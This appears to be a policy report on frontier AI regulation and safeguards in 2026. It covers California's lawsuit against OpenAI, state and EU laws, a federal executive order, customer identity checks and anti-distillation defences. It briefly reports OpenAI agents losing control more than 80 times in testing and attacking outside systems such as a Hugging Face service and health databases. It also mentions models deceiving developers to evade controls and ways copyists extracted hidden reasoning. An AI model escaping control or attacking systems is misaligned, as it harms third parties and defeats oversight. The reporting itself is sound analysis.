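On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on grounds that do not depend on proving that anyone at the company intended a break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions.

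These claims fit the facts better than a hacking charge because they concern people's decisions about which safeguards to remove, how to isolate the test and what to tell the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. Such an order could cover testing inside the company, where safeguards against misuse by customers have no effect.

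OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. Those steps may affect what a court orders, because an injunction mainly governs future conduct, but they do not address the claim that earlier statements were misleading.

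The nuisance claim is harder to prove. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. California courts have extended the concept before, notably in 2017, when an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Here, however, the intrusion affected a single company, Hugging Face, which contained it. Bonta responds that the danger is general. The complaint alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He argues that such conduct could put critical infrastructure at risk. That possibility may not be enough if the court requires proof of actual harm to the public.

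Other states may follow. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the same attack in August. Separate state lawsuits could produce different rules for how one company isolates its tests, and judges would have to set technical standards after each failure. A specific duty to contain hacking-capable models during testing, with inspectors able to check the containment beforehand, would be clearer for developers and would protect hospital and power-grid operators before an agent reached them.

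## Laws and federal reviews aimed at frontier developers

California's lawsuit against OpenAI applies general consumer and nuisance law to a frontier developer, but legislators in California, New York and Brussels have written rules specifically for frontier developers. These rules specify the harms they are meant to reduce and apply regardless of who the customer is. Testing models and improving safeguards therefore counts directly towards compliance with them, but does little to satisfy sanctions law.

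### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

The act concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

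- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition has no separate category for disrupting infrastructure, so an attack on a power grid counts only if it causes enough casualties or damage. The wording on cyberattacks also seems to exclude attacks that people closely supervise. The spies who used Claude in 2025 stepped in at several decision points, so a similar operation might fall outside the definition however much damage it did.

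A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

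The compute threshold may exclude many of the models that matter most, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but these would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

Enforcement has been limited. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the act when it released a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI had not applied safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that also had high autonomy. The dispute shows a weakness in the act. Each company writes the standard it must meet, so it has a reason to write it loosely.

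The state has not publicly announced a penalty under SB 53. Its November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack asks for penalties under the older unfair competition law, which are far smaller. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the amount as $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be:

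80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The number of violations could be much higher if the court counted one for each misled customer. The state also demands that OpenAI give up profits, which could cost the company more than the penalties.

It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was physically hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. However, the act's definition of a critical incident also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attorney general could argue that the July events met that description, and OpenAI could dispute both the deception and the increase in risk.

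Private groups cannot collect SB 53's penalties, so they too are relying on older laws. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which seeks orders from a San Francisco court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, and SpaceX's AI companies. The complaint cites incidents in which models acted against outside systems, including an Australian government healthcare database.

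### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had passed a stricter bill that prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53, with similar thresholds and a duty to publish and follow a safety framework.

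New York's law differs from California's mainly in supervision and timing. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

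### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU has gone further than either state. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

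The details are in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. A company can sign it to show compliance or prove compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The safety and security chapter requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks, including on infrastructure; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, they must reduce the risk or withhold the model.

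The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under Article 55.

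| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 55 and the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days; 2 for serious infrastructure disruption |
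| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

Only the EU imposes a general duty to reduce the risk itself. The two American acts require a developer to keep the commitments in its framework, so they prevent harm only as far as those commitments do. None of the three laws makes a developer automatically liable when a user gets a dangerous answer. A developer whose model helps a criminal may have complied fully with SB 53 if it followed a sound published plan. Sanctions law is stricter here, because a company can violate it by serving one blocked person by mistake.

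### Attempts to override state law

The Trump administration wants to prevent states from regulating AI separately. An executive order in December 2025 told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and raised the possibility of withholding federal funds from states that had them, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, would require an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law.

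Supporters of pre-emption tried to include it in the defence bill in late 2025. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive federal AI bill, but it had still not passed in mid-November 2026 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). No court appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December.

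Gao reports that OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace state laws. Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless the federal law is at least as strong. It also supports mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal government has no equivalent of SB 53. Its main policy on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order focuses on cybersecurity and does not specifically address chemical or biological weapons.

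The order directs officials to create a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

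Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before the model goes to trusted partners, although many accounts describe it as a review before public release. The order does not specify how long those partners may have the model to themselves, how officials should choose them, or when everyone else gets access. A developer could therefore follow the order and still wait much longer than 30 days to launch publicly.

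Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute to support it, and the order cites none.

The order also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury Department with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. AI companies and infrastructure operators may join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm which are real, and decide which to fix first. Coordination matters because several companies' models may find the same flaw in hospital software at about the same time, and the software's maker can fix only a limited number of flaws at once. The order also directs officials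 to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### The first release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic and before officials had finished designing the voluntary review. The company had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it limited access to partners whose names it had shared with officials. There were about 20 partners, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, and other organisations could not see the list or apply to join it. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

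The delay lasted only 12 days, but nobody outside the process could tell what requirements the model had to meet. The government does not appear to have published any findings about GPT-5.6 or explained why it was safe to release widely in July but not in June.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials discussed it with more than ten companies in a closed meeting. Gao writes that only those companies would receive the details, and that some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. The government had not put any one department in charge.

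The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) listed several unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before and after release.

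Secrecy also gives the companies at the meeting an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that groups on both the left and the right wanted the text published. The review exempts open-weight models, which spares small developers a burden but leaves unreviewed the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

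In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce these promises. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and continued to oppose federal legislation.

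### Whether this amounts to licensing

Executive Order 14409 does not formally require a licence, because it does not make it illegal to release a model without a review. The dispute is about what happens to a company that refuses a review.

Critics answer that the June export order showed companies the likely consequence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the review "voluntary" in name only, because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. The paper accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to the lack of public rules, which would let a president favour friendly companies or give one political party early access to a new model. It presents the second danger as hypothetical.

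Some conservatives and libertarians reach a similar conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day GPT-5.6 launched, describes the system as "de facto involuntary licensing" and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. The criticism therefore does not depend on opposition to Trump. However, Adam Conner wrote both the Lawfare article and the Center for American Progress piece, so they are not independent sources.

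The administration rejects this description. A White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach" to working with industry, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the restrictions on Anthropic as a step towards objective standards. Officials can also point to the speed of the GPT-5.6 review, which took place when Congress had not agreed on a law.

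Speed matters because a model's hacking ability can improve greatly between releases, while a regulation can take years to write. Keeping the government's tests secret prevents attackers from learning which weaknesses worry officials most, and developers from training their models to pass. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the classified benchmark as a sound basis for reviewing models but criticizes the order for not making review mandatory.

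The critics are right about how the system worked in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news", and the company waited for approval before going further. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, since Just Security notes that it planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations, but without pressure it would hardly have given up the open launch it had planned. It is less clear how much pressure the framework has put on developers since August, because there is no public case of a company refusing a review.

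The threat of an export order is also limited, because such an order rests on a disputed reading of the law and cannot directly bar American users. A developer that can reliably check users' nationality could defy officials and keep its domestic customers, but it would still risk losing its foreign ones.

The arguments for secrecy justify classifying the tests but not hiding the rules of the review. The government could publish which kinds of model the review covers, how long it may take, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal, without revealing any test questions. At present, if officials pressure a developer informally, it may have no formal decision to challenge, and the executive order expressly creates no rights enforceable in court.

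The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. It sees two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this. Such a law would openly create the kind of mandatory control that Executive Order 14409 disclaims, but companies would know the conditions in advance and could contest decisions.

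## Checking identity, location, ownership and content in practice

Sanctions and export controls require developers to know certain facts about their customers. Developers have to turn those requirements into checks that software can run on millions of accounts. The cheapest checks are also the easiest to evade, so developers usually apply light checks to everyone and save stricter ones for suspicious accounts or dangerous model abilities.

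### Location

Checking an IP address costs almost nothing. Every connection has one, and commercial databases match it to a country. But the developer sees only the address of the last computer in the chain, so a user in Shanghai who connects through a relay server in Japan appears to be in Japan. The check also gives the wrong location for people who aren't trying to hide theirs, such as an employee in Toronto whose company routes all its traffic through Dubai.

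Payment details are harder to fake. According to Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who studied the resale of Claude in 2026, Anthropic requires a phone number, a credit card from a supported country and a matching billing address. These rules shut out people without an international card, but they only show where a customer banks and don't confirm the customer's location.

Anthropic also checks the time zone on a user's computer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. If someone with a Canadian card and a Canadian IP address had a computer set to Tehran time, Anthropic would have reason to ask about it. The check is less useful for distinguishing users in Singapore from users in China, because Singapore and Beijing share the same time. This matters because Singapore had the world's highest use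 of Claude per person in April 2026, which Qian presents as a sign of hidden Chinese demand.

### Identity and nationality

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company may ask when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for ID before giving them API access to some models.

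The direct cost of checking identity is modest. The payments company Stripe has advertised checks of this kind at $1.50 each, so checking 10 million users would cost $15 million. Losing customers who refuse to hand over a passport could cost a developer much more.

Nationality is harder to establish than identity. An ordinary US driving licence does not show citizenship. A Canadian passport shows citizenship but not whether the holder has a US green card. Green card holders are not foreign persons under the EAR, so the developer would need a second document to check. Anthropic had no system for checking citizenship or green card status when the June 2026 order barred foreign persons from two models.

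Even checking the account holder would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such an order also affects foreign employees who use a model through their company's internal tools. If 5,000 employees of a bank use one API account, the developer sees one customer, and only the bank knows which employees are foreign.

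### Ownership

To find out who owns a customer, a developer can ask for a list of shareholders, search company registers and buy commercial data. The UK publishes the names of people who hold more than 25 percent of a company, but other registers are less useful. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers, and in March 2025 the United States exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to the Treasury. Tracing ownership through several countries can take an analyst hours, which is impractical for a $20 subscription.

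Anthropic nevertheless adopted its own ownership rule in September 2025. The rule bars organisations controlled from places where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China, regardless of where those organisations operate. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their foreign subsidiaries could use Claude for the same ends or to train competing models.

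Anthropic's ownership rule is much broader than sanctions law because it covers companies that are not on any government list. Its ownership threshold is slightly narrower, since it applies only to stakes of more than 50 percent, while OFAC's 50 Percent Rule also includes a stake of exactly half. A joint venture split evenly between a Chinese company and a German one would pass Anthropic's ownership test, though Anthropic could still decide that the Chinese partner controlled it.

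The Financial Times later found Chinese companies using Claude despite the ban. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, Ant Financial gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore business. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through VPNs. Other companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no US or Chinese law.

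A search of company records could have exposed Ant's Singapore business, but it would not have helped with ByteDance's engineers, who signed up as individuals. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, the platform may hold the records the developer needs.

Anthropic describes itself as the only frontier developer that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. If that is right, a subsidiary that Anthropic turns away can lawfully buy a similar service from an American competitor.

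### Customers who resell access

Many businesses build products on a developer's API and choose their own users. The developer can require them by contract to screen those users, block access from embargoed places and keep records for inspection. These clauses are easy to write, but they depend on the businesses being honest, and the Exodus settlement showed that OFAC gives little credit for terms that nobody enforces.

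Qian describes a large grey market of dishonest resellers. Services known in Chinese as "transfer stations" forward requests through accounts in permitted countries and sell access for as little as a tenth of the official price. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. The sources of the accounts include false identities, stolen cards and other people's unused allowances. The developer sees the relay instead of the user, and when the developer bans an account, the operator switches to another.

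Some people whose requests are relayed may not know they are using an American model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One of these customers was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, and Anthropic believes the customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek relayed requests from someone working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry.

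If these reports are accurate, even a perfect check of the account holders would have missed the people who matter most under export law. Anthropic identified them from what they had typed. That is a strong reason to monitor content as well as accounts, but monitoring also gives the developer knowledge that creates a duty to act.

### Programmes for trusted users

Developers increasingly block the use of their models' most dangerous abilities by default and relax the restrictions for people they have checked. Anthropic began doing this for cybersecurity with Project Glasswing. By November 2026, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions than its public counterpart, Fable 5.2.

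OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individual security specialists can verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and initially limited it to approved business customers in the United States. Google has taken applications for Sec-Gemini, an experimental cybersecurity model, since April 2025.

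These programmes are small enough for staff to consider each applicant's employer and reasons for applying, which is not possible with mass-market sign-ups. Staff still cannot verify each task. An approved hospital researcher could misuse the model, or someone could steal the researcher's password, so the developer has to keep monitoring use.

Admission to a programme is also not legal permission. A French laboratory that passes OpenAI's checks could still need an American export licence for a particular answer. But a developer that has already recorded who the user is and where they work can tell much more easily whether a licence is needed.

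### Why most flags are wrong

Identity checks leave open what the customer asks. Consider a hypothetical service that receives 100 million prompts, 1,000 of which seek technical information described on a control list. Its classifier catches 99 percent of those prompts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 correct flags

99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false flags

990 ÷ 100,990 ≈ 1%

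Only about one flag in 100 is correct, because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take about 8,400 hours, or roughly four years for one full-time employee. If the service blocked every flagged prompt automatically, it would refuse about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped.

A false-flag rate of 0.1 percent is realistic for a good classifier. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that one Fable 5 safeguard, which hinders the use of Claude to develop competing models, would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. On this service that would be 30,000 prompts, including any the safeguard correctly caught.

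A second classifier, run only on the flagged prompts, can reduce the share of false flags. If it keeps 99 percent of the correct flags and discards 99 percent of the false ones, about 980 correct flags and 1,000 false ones remain, so nearly half are correct. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because two classifiers given the same text tend to make some of the same mistakes.

Not all of the 990 correct flags are violations. Suppose 600 come from US citizens in the United States, to whom an answer is not an export. Of the other 390, suppose 300 concern already published methods, which the EAR generally do not control. That leaves 90 answers, about one in 1,100 of the original flags, that might need a licence, depending on the destination.

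The legal answer depends on the user's nationality and on whether the method has been published, but neither changes the prompt, so the classifier's score stays the same. A developer that has checked users' documents can take nationality into account, but it would have to search the world's technical literature to apply the exclusion for published information. Training classifiers to recognise dangerous subjects, as Anthropic did for nuclear weapons, is more practical, though the result will only roughly match the law.

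### When the harm is in the total

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is hard to detect because every answer may be harmless and lawful. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that secretly distill someone else's model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a typical prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. A market researcher might write the same prompt. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

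Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that February of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, described by Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*: 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, from more than 25,000 accounts. The average account sent at most 26 requests a day:

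28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26

A limit on each account's use would therefore have caught little. Anthropic says it linked the accounts in the February campaigns through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and technical data about the requests. It says some of that data matched the public profiles of staff at the laboratories.

Its September report made further allegations:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
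|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The report also accuses SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company to collect them.

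Anthropic's security concern is that a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. In its own experiments, distillation helped a model towards dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject, probably because the copying model learns to reason better in general. A classifier that blocks every question about viruses would not prevent this.

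The accused companies do not appear to have published a detailed answer to these figures. DeepSeek did respond to a similar accusation from OpenAI in 2025. It told the reviewers of a paper in *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have contained AI-generated text.

There is independent evidence that the practice is common, but not that these companies committed fraud. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. It also notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that prominent early research on reasoning relied on Google's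 Gemini.

Fortune (2026) described a global debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's complaint about copying is weaker because the company agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. But that does not excuse using stolen credit cards or sending customers' private conversations to another company without telling them.

### The countermeasures of October 2026

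The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is the most valuable material for someone trying to copy the model. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Anthropic's defences therefore focus on hiding the full reasoning.

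Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and customers send it back so that the model can continue a long task. Some copyists had altered earlier parts of the conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if the earlier conversation has been changed. On most affected models, this check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, but on the newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone.

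Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning, and says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. It lowers the usage limits of accounts that are used for repeated attempts. Since 24 September, customers have also had to pay for a blocked request if the safeguard that blocked it is accurate enough.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data copyists harvest fell by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more precise claim, which concerns "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" and does not mean that copyists collect 90 percent fewer ordinary answers. Anthropic had also found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges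 than the accused companies had collected, so even a tenth of the earlier volume might be useful.

Some outside evidence suggests the defences work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported in November that Z.AI's next flagship model was late, and that one anonymous source partly blamed safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It had released a smaller new model that week, so the safeguards had not stopped its progress.

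Legitimate developers bear some of the burden. They may need to rewrite programs that shorten or rearrange long conversations, and customers still have to pay for requests that the classifier wrongly blocks. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away copyists, who were paying customers.

Those copying a model's abilities can also switch to a developer with weaker safeguards. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking abilities and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. If one company succeeds in preventing copying, it may therefore mostly shift the problem to its competitors unless they adopt similar measures.

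### Two bills against distillation

Members of Congress have proposed two closely related bills. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April, and the House referred it to its Foreign Affairs Committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

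Both bills define a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The extraction must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's answers to train another model.

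The government could infer the purpose from the pattern of use, including its volume, timing and coordination across accounts. This works well for distillation because officials would not have to find a harmful answer. Both bills also cover foreigners who knowingly supply accounts that let companies in China or Russia evade a developer's location rules. They exempt services that only help people in such countries reach the internet for free expression.

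The BLADE Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify the attackers. BIS would then have to add them to the Entity List, and the president would have to block their property under IEEPA unless he certified that a waiver was in the national interest. Under the House bill, the Secretary of State would identify the attackers.

For hosted models, the sanctions would matter more than the Entity List because they would prohibit every American developer from serving the company, whether or not remote access counts as an export.

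The definition is too broad for such a severe penalty. It sets no minimum scale, despite the words "Large-scale" in the BLADE Act's title, and it covers a mere breach of contract. A student in Lyon who trained a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would meet the definition. The student would also count as a "person of concern" under the BLADE Act and an "entity of concern" under the House bill, because each label covers any foreigner who carries out an extraction attack. A developer could change who is liable to sanctions by rewriting its terms of service. Requiring both fraud and a substantial volume would focus the law on the conduct that worries its sponsors.

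The existing powers also go unused for diplomatic reasons. Uren cites a report that the administration held back in June from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no company had since been listed over distillation by mid-October. Zhou adds that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, had suggested that companies' technical defences could reduce the need for government action. The BLADE Act would make inaction harder by requiring the president to justify each waiver to Congress.

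### What stricter identity checks would cost

A developer could make many of these evasions harder by requiring a passport from every user, but that would create a large store of sensitive documents linked to people's private questions. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. A developer can reduce this risk by having a specialist company check the document, report only the result and delete the copy, but users would have to trust both companies.

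Universal checks would also exclude many people whom the law allows a developer to serve. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. A journalist or dissident may have identification but also good reason not to link it to a conversation. Most of the burden would fall on foreign users if developers treated an unfamiliar document or a foreign address as a warning sign.

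Determined buyers would still find accounts. Qian argues that each new control has created a business in evading it, and that some sellers recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks for others. Criminals may later use those people's faces and documents for fraud. The same market could also give a terrorist anonymous access to a model, so the weakness extends beyond the contest between the United States and China.

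Others would switch to open-weight models, which they can run without showing anyone a document. Zhou describes proposals in Congress to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and the Defense Department, but these would not affect most private users in the United States or anyone abroad. When a lawful user doing ordinary work leaves for an open-weight model, the developer mainly loses a customer. If that user later turns to something dangerous, the developer also loses the chance to notice it.

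It therefore makes sense to require stricter checks for more dangerous abilities. Someone who wants help with an essay should face only the basic location and sanctions checks, while someone who wants a model to find flaws in hospital software should have to prove who they are and where they work. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models, though all seven accused laboratories had targeted its public ones. It could have missed an attempt, but a few hundred vetted organisations are far easier to monitor than millions of anonymous accounts.
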